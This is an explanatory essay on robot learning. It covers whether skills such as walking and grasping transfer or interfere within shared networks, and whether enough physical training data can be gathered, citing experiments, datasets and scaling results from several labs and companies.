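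The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the experts their subjects. Mixtral's developers checked whether the 2023 language model's eight experts per layer specialised in fields such as biology and philosophy, and found no clear pattern. A mixture-of-experts robot model won't necessarily have one expert for walking and another for grasping.

Yet a network can also develop separate parts for tasks that people would recognise as different, even when its design contains no experts. In 2022 the neuroscientist Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained one image network to recognise faces, another to recognise objects and a third to do both. Each single-task network did poorly at the other's task, but the combined network did about as well as each of them at its own. When the team disabled the units in the combined network that mattered most for faces, face recognition suffered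 badly and object recognition much less. Disabling the most important object units had the opposite effect. The network had learned to separate the two tasks, mostly in its later layers. Dobs and colleagues suggest that the human brain may have developed its specialised face areas for a similar reason.

This weakens an argument that Goldfeder and colleagues make for separate AIs, which is that tasks sharing a network interfere with each other. Training can reduce the interference by giving the tasks different parts of the network while they still share the early layers. But recognising faces and recognising objects are both visual tasks, and the experiment involved no movement, so it can't show that walking and grasping would divide as neatly.

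### One system or several?

Whether a layered robot counts as one general system depends partly on what the person asking wants to know.

There is a good case for counting a layered machine as one system. It takes in one instruction and produces commands for every motor. In the original Helix, training adjusted both networks to reduce the same error, and neither is of much use without the other. Google DeepMind likewise presents its models as one system. People are layered too. Someone who trips on a kerb starts to recover through reflexes before making any conscious decision, and we still regard them as one person.

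The case against treating the joined parts as one general system is that they are replaceable and don't learn from each other. The Gemini reasoning model can work with Spot's software or a human operator in place of the VLA, so it is hard to regard the two as a single system. Training on more recorded human movement would make System 0 steadier but wouldn't help System 2 recognise a dishwasher. Supporters of a general model expect practice at one skill to improve the others, but putting two networks in the same robot doesn't make that happen.

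The case for separate parts supports separate specialised fields less than it appears to, because the layers in Helix 02 don't correspond to walking, grasping and vision. System 1 handles all three at once, so an engineer who wants to improve it has to know something about each. The robot in Chen and colleagues' experiment is closer to the old division, because it leaves the details of walking to a separate controller. If more companies follow Figure, the main specialism left will be fast balance control, which is a much narrower subject than locomotion.

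Even that division may not be permanent, because it depends partly on hardware. Running a network the size of System 2 at 200 updates a second would require reading about 2,800 gigabytes a second. The best data-centre chips can already do this, but they draw several hundred watts, a heavy load for a humanoid's battery.

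## Does learning one skill help a robot learn another?

With fast enough onboard chips, a single large network might control a robot's legs, hands and cameras. That would remove one practical reason for using separate networks, but it wouldn't make any skill easier to learn. For that, training on one task has to help the network learn others (transfer) without making it worse at them (interference).

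The argument for lasting specialisation is about transfer between different skills, such as grasping and walking, but most experiments measure transfer between similar tasks or between robot bodies. If practising on bottles helps a robot learn to pick up a mug faster, that is transfer between similar tasks, but the robot may be no better at walking.

### When two tasks share a network

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error on a task, called the loss. The gradient $g$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so training moves every parameter the opposite way. If tasks A and B share parameters, a step taken for A also changes the loss on B:

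$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \; g_A \cdot g_B$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Practice at A also improves B if the dot product is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative. If the tasks depend on entirely different parameters, the dot product is zero and neither task affects the other.

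Suppose a robot arm has only two adjustable numbers. The first, $w_1$, sets how strongly the arm steers towards its target, and the second, $w_2$, sets how much faster or slower than normal it moves. Carrying a full cup works best at $(1, -2)$ and tossing a ball into a basket works best at $(1, 2)$. The loss on each task is the squared distance from its best setting:

$$L_{\text{cup}} = (w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 + 2)^2, \qquad L_{\text{ball}} = (w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 2)^2$$

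At the starting point $(0, 0)$ both losses are 5. The gradients are $(-2, 4)$ for the cup and $(-2, -4)$ for the ball, so the dot product is $4 - 16 = -12$. It is negative because the two tasks need the same change in steering but opposite changes in speed, and the speed term is larger. A training step for the cup with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the settings to $(0.2, -0.4)$. This lowers the cup's loss to 3.2 but raises the ball's to 6.4. (The formula gives 6.2 because it is accurate only for very small steps.)

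Training equally on both tasks leads to $(1, 0)$, where the arm moves at normal speed. This is too fast for the cup and too slow for the ball, and both losses are 4. Changing the balance of the data lowers one loss but raises the other. With nine cup examples for every ball example, training settles at a speed of $-1.6$, which gives a loss of 0.16 for the cup and 12.96 for the ball.

A better solution is to give the network more capacity and a label that identifies the task. The label $c$ is $-1$ for the cup and $+1$ for the ball, and the extra capacity is a third number, $w_3$, which makes the speed $w_2 + c\,w_3$. At the same starting point, the gradients become $(-2, 4, -4)$ and $(-2, -4, -4)$. Their dot product is $4 - 16 + 16 = +4$, so practice with the cup now helps with the ball. The settings $(1, 0, 2)$ do both tasks perfectly. The arm needs both additions, because the speed would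 be the same for both tasks without the label, and the label affects the speed only through $w_3$.

In a real network with billions of parameters, these dot products keep changing during training. Nobody can tell from the tasks alone whether learning one will help a robot learn another, so researchers have to train networks on separate and combined data and compare the robots' performance.

### Between tasks and objects

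*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful comparisons between robot policies trained on many handling tasks and policies trained on one. The institute calls the first kind "large behavior models". Its team pretrained them on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 of its own tasks and public robot data. The team then fine-tuned a model on each test task and compared it with a policy of the same design trained only on that task.

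The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots. The people running them didn't know which policy was in control. For each arrangement of objects, they tried every policy in random order, and between trials they put the objects back by matching the camera view to a reference image. Each policy had 50 attempts at each real task under each set of conditions. With that many attempts, chance alone can still easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points between two policies that each succeed about half the time. Many robotics experiments use only 10 or 20 attempts.

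Pretraining greatly reduced the amount of data needed. In simulation, the pretrained models needed less than 30% of the usual demonstrations to match policies trained from scratch. On a real robot laying a breakfast table, a pretrained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than a single-task policy did with all of them, and the single-task policy never completed the job.

Pretraining also helped when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of pretraining, the fine-tuned models were clearly better than single-task policies on 3 under normal conditions, and better on 10 when the team altered the conditions. Adding tasks to the pretraining data also improved results on new tasks, especially when the new task had few demonstrations.

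The general model performed much worse without fine-tuning. In eight real-robot comparisons with single-task policies, it was worse in three and never detectably better. The Toyota team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may explain part of this. Fine-tuning didn't always work either. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position. Overall, the study is strong evidence that learning other handling tasks makes a new one easier to learn, but its most successful policies were still those the team had specialised at the end.

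That last round of training can cover many tasks. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let a general policy practise many tasks at once. Their best method also trained a critic, a second network that predicts how well a movement will turn out, and adjusted the policy to favour movements the critic scored highly. The policy improved on tasks it had not practised, including some with new scenes and new types of object, and improved more when the practice tasks were more varied. A policy that was simply fine-tuned on successful attempts lost some of its earlier abilities.

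#### A large gap between specialists and a generalist

An experiment with a four-fingered robot hand seems to favour specialists. Lee, Heo and Yang (2026), in *UniDex-ViTac*, used reinforcement learning to train ten specialist policies in simulation, each to grasp and lift one object, such as a mug or a power drill. They then trained one general policy to imitate 10,000 of the specialists' successful lifts. The specialists succeeded 94.3% of the time on average, and the general policy 68.3%.

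Much of that gap may come from differences in input rather than from sharing a network. The specialists received information that a real robot would not have, including the object's exact position, mass and friction, and a recorded human movement to follow. The generalist had only a depth camera, the positions of its own joints and four touch signals that showed whether a fingertip was in contact.

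Another result from the same work is better evidence of interference. Lee and colleagues trained a single network by reinforcement learning on all ten objects, with the same kinds of input and the same scoring rule as the specialists. It had 10,000 rounds of training, as many as the ten specialists combined, but its final success rate was only 56%. The network was the same size as one specialist, so it had a tenth of their combined capacity. Its inputs also don't appear to include the object's shape, which a shared network needs because it handles more than one object. Too little capacity and missing information about the object also caused the conflict between the cup and the ball, so a larger network with a description of each object might do much better.

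The general policy transferred to new objects. On a real robot, which it had never trained on, it lifted familiar objects in 42 of 60 attempts and unfamiliar ones in 31 of 50. Each specialist had learned to lift only one object, so there was no obvious way to use the specialists on an unfamiliar one.

### How π0.7 learns from good and bad attempts

Labels allowed Physical Intelligence to train π0.7, its general model from April 2026, on clumsy demonstrations, failures and the attempts of earlier models. The company added three labels to the text that accompanied each recording:

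- **Speed**: the length of the whole recording, to the nearest 500 time steps. A label of 8,000 means about 160 seconds on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second.
- **Quality**: a score from 1 to 5, given by a person.
- **Mistake**: whether the robot was making an error in that part of the recording, such as missing a grasp.

When the robot works, the software always asks for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. It sets the speed so that the robot should finish faster than in about 85% of the recordings of that task. During training, the software sometimes left the labels out, so the model can also produce movements without them. This makes it possible to exaggerate their effect. For each small adjustment to a planned movement, the software calculates one version with the labels, $d_{\text{with}}$, and one without, $d_{\text{without}}$, and then uses

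$$d = d_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(d_{\text{with}} - d_{\text{without}})$$

where $\beta$ is between 1.3 and 2.2. If the labels would raise a value from 1.0 to 1.2, for example, a $\beta$ of 1.7 raises it to 1.54.

To test the labels, the company ranked its laundry recordings by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Models with labels kept improving as weaker recordings were added, while models without labels could get worse. The same recordings therefore led to transfer or interference, depending on whether the model had labels to tell the weaker recordings from the better ones.

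The variety of tasks in the training data also mattered. In another test, the company removed the 20% of its robot data with the most varied tasks, and the model became much worse at short tasks it hadn't trained on, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee maker. Removing a random 20% reduced its performance far less.

#### Comparison with the specialists

Physical Intelligence had used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for folding laundry, making espresso and building cardboard boxes. Without any fine-tuning, π0.7 performed about as well as each of them. It completed more successful attempts per hour than the specialists did when building boxes and folding the most difficult laundry items. It also roughly matched specialists trained by imitation on other jobs, including making a peanut butter sandwich and slicing a courgette.

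However, π0.7's training data included recordings from the specialists' reinforcement learning, so it could copy techniques they had discovered through practice. A version trained without any recordings of the company's models working on their own did worse on all the laundry, espresso and box tasks. Those recordings included attempts by other models, so the test doesn't show how much the specialists contributed. Still, the company would not have had some of this data if it had never trained specialists.

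The result supports the view that a general model can learn specialists' skills, but not that it can do without specialists. A general model can also help train a specialist. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from a general model to start training a small specialist, which then improves through its own practice. Only the specialist runs on the robot, which saves computing.

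### Between robot bodies

Transfer between robot bodies became a large research effort in 2023 with Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in many laboratories. In *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024) cite the models trained on it as evidence that a general policy can beat one trained only on the target robot and task. Those early models controlled only single arms, all with the same kind of camera view and command format.

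Doshi and colleagues trained one network, CrossFormer, on robots with much less in common. The training data contained 900,000 recordings from 20 robots, including single arms, pairs of arms, wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. All the robots shared the central part of the network, but each type had its own output layer, since a wheeled robot needs two numbers for its next waypoint and a pair of arms needs 14 joint positions. The team also used CrossFormer to fly a small drone, although the training data contained no drones. The drone stayed at a fixed height and followed the same kind of waypoints as the wheeled robots.

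On average, CrossFormer succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 67% for networks of the same design each trained on a single robot's data. Some of the tests were small, with six attempts per policy on the wheeled robot and three on the drone, so the 6-point difference could easily be chance. Doshi and colleagues conclude that sharing a network did no harm, but that their results "do not yet show significant positive transfer" between bodies. They also weighted the training data by hand, favouring recordings from the robots they planned to test.

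Even without transfer, this result is important to people who want one model, because very different robots can share most of a network without the serious interference that many people expected. But the main reason for sharing was to reduce the amount of data each robot needs, and it doesn't do that.

Later work found clearer benefits when the bodies were more alike. In the walking experiment with about 1,000 simulated robots, adding new bodies to the training set helped the network control unfamiliar robots more than adding data from the same few bodies did. All the robots had to move across the ground, so the network could learn a general relationship between a body's shape and how it walks.

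#### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence's most striking example of transfer between robot bodies is folding laundry. The company had collected most of its folding data on pairs of small, light arms. It then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are much heavier industrial arms with a longer reach. The model's training data included UR5e arms doing other jobs, but not folding laundry.

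π0.7 folded a shirt successfully in 80% of attempts. For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced robot operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, to steer the same arms. They had never folded shirts on a UR5e either, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators got slightly further on average, completing 90.9% of the steps compared with 85.6% for the model. They would probably have improved with practice on the new arms, so the comparison is with a skilled person's first attempts and not with the best a person can do.

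In the training data, operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the larger UR5e arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits those arms better. It did best when a separate image model generated a picture for it of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The picture could show a sensible grip for the new arms even though no recording did.

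This is much stronger transfer than CrossFormer achieved, but between more similar robots, since both have two arms, cameras and two-fingered grippers. Physical Intelligence also reports that success rates are typically between 60% and 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a new robot, and often exceed 90% for familiar tasks. It adds that the dataset is so large that it is hard to be certain any task is completely new.

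### Between walking and grasping

The central question is whether learning to walk helps a robot handle objects, or vice versa. The evidence differs greatly depending on whether "walking" means choosing where to go or controlling the legs.

#### Finding the way and reaching for things

Training on navigation data can help a robot arm. In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) trained one policy on 18 sets of recordings from robot arms, mobile robots and cars. Half of the training examples came from arms and half from the other machines. The policy received its goal as a picture.

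Yang and colleagues expected data from wheeled robots and data from robot arms to help each other in training because the cameras on both record similar changes as the robots move. When a wheeled robot with a front camera moves left, the objects in its picture shift to the right, and the same happens when an arm with a wrist camera moves left. They rearranged the commands so that "left" meant the same thing for both, which should make the gradients for the two tasks agree more often.

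Adding the navigation data raised the policy's success rate on five tabletop tasks by 20% compared with arm data alone. The benefit was largest when the arm had to pick a particular unfamiliar object out of a cluttered group, which it did 55% of the time with the navigation data and 20% without. When the policy had no picture of the goal and could pick up any object, it succeeded 45% of the time with the navigation data and 40% without, so the data had mainly taught it to judge where it was in relation to its goal. Recordings from indoor spaces helped but those from forest trails did not, perhaps because rooms contain more sharp edges and clearly outlined objects.

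Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Adding arm data improved navigation by 5% to 7%, which Yang and colleagues say could be random variation.

The policy was also tested on a robot with both wheels and arms, which was not in the training data. The robot had to approach a table, pick up an egg and put it on a plate, and it succeeded half the time. Failures often happened because the base stopped where the arm couldn't reach the egg properly. The robot could drive and grasp, but neither kind of training data had taught it to position its base for the next grasp.

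One of the robots in the study had four legs, but the policy only set its direction of travel, while the robot's own controller moved the joints. The experiment is therefore good evidence of transfer between navigation and grasping, but it provides no evidence about balance.

#### Controlling the legs

A direct test would be to train one network on leg and hand data together, a second on leg data alone and a third on hand data alone, then compare their walking and grasping. CrossFormer comes closest to this test, because the same network controlled robot arms and set the target angles for a four-legged robot's 12 leg joints. It did about as well on each robot as networks trained on that robot alone.

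The way Doshi and colleagues built CrossFormer may explain why the skills neither helped nor harmed each other. The four-legged robot used only 59 readings about its own body, whereas the arms used camera images, and the robot and the arms had separate output layers. The four-legged robot's data was 25 minutes of walking, generated by a policy that had already learned to walk in simulation. With so little in common, the two skills may have relied on largely different parameters in the shared part of the network, which would make the dot product of their gradients close to zero. The four-legged robot also had no arms, so it never had to keep its balance while carrying something.

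Whole-body controllers for humanoids provide some indirect evidence. Nvidia's SONIC, which learned many kinds of movement, did better than a controller built only for walking. This suggests learning other movements can help with walking, although SONIC also had far more data and a bigger network. In the Athena-WBC experiments, a single policy roughly matched the specialist policies, so combining skills caused little interference but brought no large benefit. None of these controllers is responsible for finding objects or choosing how to grip them.

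#### Walking and handling in one job

Humanoid tasks that combine walking with handling objects show how well one policy can perform several such tasks, but they don't separate the effects of the two skills. In *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Discrete VLA Model*, Shao, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) called Holo-M on 24 simulated tasks. They tested it on six, with 30 attempts at each, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of the six. The general model succeeded in 143 of 180 attempts (79%), and the specialists in 163 (91%).

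Other models lost more when one version had to do everything:

| Model | One general version | A specialist for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Holo-M | 143 of 180 | 163 of 180 |
| Ψ0, another humanoid VLA | 114 of 180 | 154 of 180 |
| ACT, designed for single skills | 79 of 180 | 149 of 180 |
| DreamZero, a world-action model | 38 of 180 | 118 of 180 |
| π0.5 | 28 of 180 | 92 of 180 |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable for models other than Holo-M, because Shao and colleagues trained the general versions themselves, in some cases adjusting only part of the network, but took the specialists' scores from the benchmark's creators.

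ACT's results suggest both interference and transfer. Its general version failed every attempt at two tasks on which its specialists succeeded about 80% of the time. But it beat the specialist at carrying an object from one table to another, succeeding 23 times out of 30 compared with 15. For Holo-M, more than half of the total gap between the specialists and the general version came from a single task. On four of the other tasks, the general version beat the specialist or was within two successes of it.

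Holo-M's specialists also came from general training, since each started as a copy of the general version. Before learning any of the benchmark tasks, an earlier version of the model trained on 31 hours of recordings from a real humanoid robot and 829 hours of recordings of people. After learning them, it succeeded in 138 of 180 attempts, compared with 119 when pretrained on the humanoid recordings alone and 53 without any pretraining. Data from other tasks clearly helped, and a final round of specialisation helped further.

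However, Holo-M doesn't control the legs directly either. It outputs a walking speed, a turning rate and a body height, and a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. Better grasping data could improve the robot's choice of where to stand but not its balance, because training never changes that controller.

#### How much this supports specialisation

Learning to handle some objects helps a robot handle others, and training one arm on a task helps similar arms perform it. Skills also transfer at least partly between navigation and grasping. It remains plausible that learning leg control and learning grasping do little for each other. The closest experiment found no significant benefit, but it was small, dates from 2024 and used a robot that couldn't carry anything.

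A robot could still have one integrated system for walking and handling objects even if learning one skill did little to help it learn the other. If the skills don't interfere, engineers can put them in one network, or in two that work together, and lose little performance. But they would have to collect enough data for each skill separately, which would take longer and cost more. Most of the extra cost would come from handling, because walking data can be produced cheaply in simulation.

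Learning one skill is most likely to help a robot learn another when both depend on the same information. A robot carrying a heavy box must account for the box's weight both to grip it and to stay upright, so a network that learned to estimate the weight for one purpose could use that estimate for the other. Walking across an empty floor and picking up a mug from a fixed stand have much less in common, and most of the available data still comes from tasks like these.

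## Can enough physical data be gathered?

If learning to walk does little to help a robot use its hands, most of the data for its hands has to come from handling objects. In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated that about 100,000 years' worth of this data was missing.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported collection of teleoperated robot recordings held about one year of data, which many people and robots working together had taken most of a year to produce. At that pace, it would take 100,000 years to gather as much data for robots as chatbots have.

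The conversion is simple arithmetic. For someone who reads 250 words a minute and never sleeps (an illustrative speed),

$$100{,}000 \text{ years} \times 525{,}960\ \frac{\text{minutes}}{\text{year}} \times 250\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{minute}} \approx 13 \text{ trillion words}$$

which is roughly the amount of text that large language models were training on in 2024.

Reading time is an odd unit for comparing the two kinds of data, though, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. An hour of reading at that speed covers 15,000 words. An hour of work by a pair of arms with 14 joints, recorded 50 times a second, produces 2.5 million joint positions as well as video. Most of those positions are almost the same as the ones just before them, so the robot's hour isn't 170 times as informative.

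No one knows how much data a robot needs, either. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said he expected robots to need much more data than language models because their job is more complex. But a 20-year-old can do most household chores after only about 13 years awake, though with a head start from evolution. Many robot models also get a head start by learning from the web what things like plates look like. The weakest part of the estimate was its assumption that people would keep collecting data at the same pace.

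### Goldberg's four sources

Goldberg considers four ways to close the gap. The first is teleoperation, where eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data.

Simulation is much faster, and he agrees that it works well for flying, walking and backflips. But with hands, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A newer benchmark, GAUGE, supports his point. It compares three simulators with measurements of real objects, and topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that none was accurate on every kind of task. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids.

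Internet video is the third source. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including many videos of people cooking and folding laundry. But software can't recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video, and Goldberg did not expect that to change in the foreseeable future.

The remaining source of data is robots already at work. Most factory robots weld or paint the same way all day, so their data has little variety and their owners save little of it. General-purpose robots would produce varied data, but nobody has such robots yet. Goldberg proposes starting with jobs where the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, such as sorting parcels.

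To make these robots reliable enough to sell, he would combine learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate programs that, for example, calculate the joint angles needed to reach a point or plan a path around obstacles. Engineers can test, repair or replace each program without changing the others. Once customers are using the robots, they earn money while recording their work, and the recordings help them improve and learn related jobs.

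Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, already does this. In four years its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, and the company has since moved into stacking parcels, a very different job. Goldberg also cites Waymo's driverless taxis. People step in remotely when an Ambi machine drops a parcel or a taxi meets something unfamiliar.

Ambi had 22 years of data, far more than the largest teleoperated collection. But the company was adding only 5.5 years of data per year, and at that pace it would need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years' worth. More parcel data also wouldn't teach a robot much about laundry. The plan depends on customers buying many more robots for many more kinds of work.

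In this plan, specialised machines are a step towards a general one because they pay for the data it needs. Goldberg accepts Sutton's argument that general learning methods eventually win. He expects general-purpose robots to be common one day, but not within ten years, partly because of the data gap.

### Data or engineering?

In May 2025 Goldberg hosted a debate at ICRA, the largest robotics research conference, on whether data would "solve" robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the debate in *Science Robotics*.

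The argument for learning from data is that it has already worked for speech, vision and language. Physical contact seems well suited to the same approach, because engineers can't write down the friction of every surface in a kitchen, but they can record what happens when a hand touches one.

The case for engineering is that physics and geometry already describe much of what a robot has to do, so a robot that uses them doesn't have to learn them from examples. Engineers can also understand each step of a program built this way and often guarantee that it will work. They can't guarantee this for a network trained end to end, which is a serious drawback in a machine that people have to stand next to.

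MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes a roboticist who thought that gathering enough data might take decades and that "we'll probably need both data and models". Russ Tedrake and Frank Park, who disagree about vision-language-action models (VLAs), both took part in the debate.

The two sides agree more than the debate's motion suggests. Goldberg favours engineering partly because it gets robots into places where they can collect data. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, itcanthink adds that access to data is changing the field whichever side is right.

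### Recording people instead of robots

Goldberg counted only recordings that pair video with a robot's motor commands. That definition excludes the largest new datasets because they contain no recordings of robots.

GEN-1 had more than 500,000 hours of people's work to learn from. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics, a Californian company whose robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, announced DYNA-2, a world-action model (WAM) trained on more than one million hours of first-person video. Dyna Robotics (2026) calls this 170 years of waking experience, which assumes a 16-hour day. At 24 hours a day, as in the calculation above for Goldberg's figure, DYNA-2's data comes to 114 years and GEN-1's to 57.

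Figure's dataset, Index, is growing much faster. The company pays people to film themselves through an app while they cook, clean, stock shelves or wait at tables. Figure's *Introducing Index* put the flow at 30 minutes of video every second when the app launched publicly. By October 2026 it was about 35 minutes a second, from more than 90,000 contributors a week, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

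$$\frac{35 \times 86{,}400}{60} = 50{,}400 \text{ hours a day}$$

or about 2,100 years of recording every year. At a constant rate, Index would reach 100,000 years after about 48 years. If the intake grew smoothly and doubled every year, the time $T$ would satisfy

$$\int_0^T 2{,}100 \times 2^t\,dt = \frac{2{,}100\,(2^T - 1)}{\ln 2} = 100{,}000$$

which gives $T \approx 5.1$ years. If the doubling came in yearly steps instead, it would take about 5.5.

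By these numbers, each contributor uploads about four hours a week, which seems realistic for paid part-time work. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase and plans to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing in a year. At a hundred times the launch rate, contributors would produce 100,000 years of video in under seven months, but with each uploading four hours a week, that would take nearly 8 million people.

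The rates are for uploads. The usable total grows more slowly because Figure's software removes poor recordings and clips that are too similar to ones it already has, while analysts look for people trying to cheat the filters. The recordings Figure collects are varied, with an average of 373 different tasks and 116 different places per 1,000 hours. When Generalist trained GEN-0, GEN-1's predecessor, it found that quality and variety mattered more than volume.

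### Why an hour of video is not an hour of practice

Video lacks the joint commands that a robot's software records during practice. *DreamDojo*, a 2026 project that trained a model on 44,000 hours of first-person video to predict the results of actions, names the scarcity of action labels as one of the main difficulties in its field. For DYNA-2, software tracked people's hands in three dimensions and used wrist position and signs of gripping in place of commands. These estimates leave out how hard the person pressed, and touch data remains scarce.

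Human bodies also differ from robots' bodies. A person can hold a jar in the palm and turn the lid with the fingertips of the same hand, but a two-fingered gripper can't. Generalist partly avoids this problem by having people work with handheld grippers, so its data is closer to robot practice than ordinary video is.

Practice also teaches a robot how to recover from its own mistakes. An experienced towel folder rarely drops a towel the way a robot does, so video of that person won't show how to recover. Chen and colleagues had this problem even with demonstrations recorded on the robot itself, and solved it by letting the robot practise.

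Dyna Robotics measured how much a model gains from video without movement labels. It started with 50,000 hours of video labelled with estimated hand movements, then added up to 50,000 hours of unlabelled video. gmagazine reports that the model's error in predicting the movements of robots it had never trained on fell from 0.34 to 0.12. Its predictions of human movement got slightly worse, so the unlabelled video seems to have mainly helped the model apply what it had learned to a different body. When the model started with 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours reduced the robot error only from 0.10 to 0.084.

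Goldberg was right that an hour of video can't replace an hour of robot data, but video can be useful with less precise finger movements than he thought necessary.

### What the new data has achieved

#### GEN-1

GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on three jobs: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same jobs, and a version of GEN-0 with no pretraining averaged 19%. Generalist used only about one hour of robot data for each of GEN-1's results. The model had never trained on a robot before, so it had to learn both the job and the robot's body from that hour of data.

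The rise from 19% to 64% is the better evidence that data improves performance, because the two versions differed mainly in pretraining. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist also increased the computing power, improved the training methods and let the robot learn from its own attempts. Any of these could account for part of the rise to 99%.

Generalist says GEN-1 doesn't reach a 99% success rate on every task the company has tried, and that some jobs need an even higher rate. The amount of data needed per task is still falling. On ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, Generalist's newer model, GEN-1.5, succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration and 83% after training on five minutes of data per task.

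#### Helix 2.5

Figure tested the value of Index in a harder setting. In September 2026 it sent humanoids controlled by Helix 2.5 into 30 rented homes around San Francisco, where it had collected no data. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the results for each job:

| Job | With Index pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
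| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

(Figure's announcement also gives the last figure as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8%.)

An attempt failed if the robot missed even one toy or needed a person to step in for safety. If the robot's success with each of the 14 toys is independent, a 40% chance of collecting them all means about a 94% chance with each one, because $0.94^{14} \approx 0.4$. Without pretraining, the chance per toy is about 81%. Pretraining therefore made the robot eight times as likely to finish the job by removing about two-thirds of its mistakes with individual toys.

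In what Figure calls a zero-shot result, only the homes and the test objects were new. The company had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each job, using data from other places. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much fine-tuning data as Helix 02 and matched the success rate Helix 02 had reached in a single place where it had trained. No test job made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used in pretraining. That could still be a lot of practice in a dataset this large, since 1.9% of a million hours is 19,000 hours.

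The two versions had the same design, the same data for each job and the same tests, so the experiment is strong evidence that recordings of people can teach a humanoid something useful. But the weaker version started from random weights. A fairer comparison would have used a version that started from a model trained on web images and text, as Helix 02 did. The experiment doesn't show how much Index would add to such a model.

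Speed is also a problem. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

### What the scaling curves measure

Robot companies now use scaling laws to justify spending on data. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of training runs of different sizes to predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power or parameters. The formula can fail outside the range covered by those runs.

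Generalist and NVIDIA measure different kinds of error. Generalist's curve for GEN-0 shows the error in predicting the next movement after fine-tuning. In its EgoScale project, NVIDIA trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and measured the error on human recordings not used in training. That error fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled. This trend can't continue forever, because the error would eventually drop below zero.

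Dyna Robotics covered the widest range. It trained the same model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of human video, then tested how well each version predicted the movements of robots in 39 tasks. The fitted formula is

$$E = 0.306 \times D^{-0.0713}$$

where $D$ is the number of hours and $E$ is the average squared error. Ten times as much video cuts the error by about 15%. At that rate, going from one million hours to Goldberg's 100,000 years would reduce it by another 38%.

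Dyna Robotics also fine-tuned each version on 14 real tasks, with at most ten hours of robot data per task:

| Hours of human video | Prediction error on robots | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% |

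The company says performance improves smoothly, but the prediction error doesn't follow the formula closely. It fell by 3%, then 29%, then 6%. Four points are too few to tell whether the 6% drop is the start of a plateau.

The lockbox shows why prediction error is a poor guide to what a robot can do. Between 100,000 and one million hours of data, the error hardly changed, yet the robot went from never turning the key to turning it nine times out of ten. A key either fits the slot or doesn't, so a slightly more accurate movement can decide whether the robot succeeds. This is encouraging for people who want to collect more data, because small gains in prediction may make whole tasks possible, but the curve can't be used to work out how many hours of data the next task will need. Dyna Robotics' announcement highlights a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90% in precise manufacturing work, but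 as topicqueue points out, the average over all 14 tasks reached only 53%.

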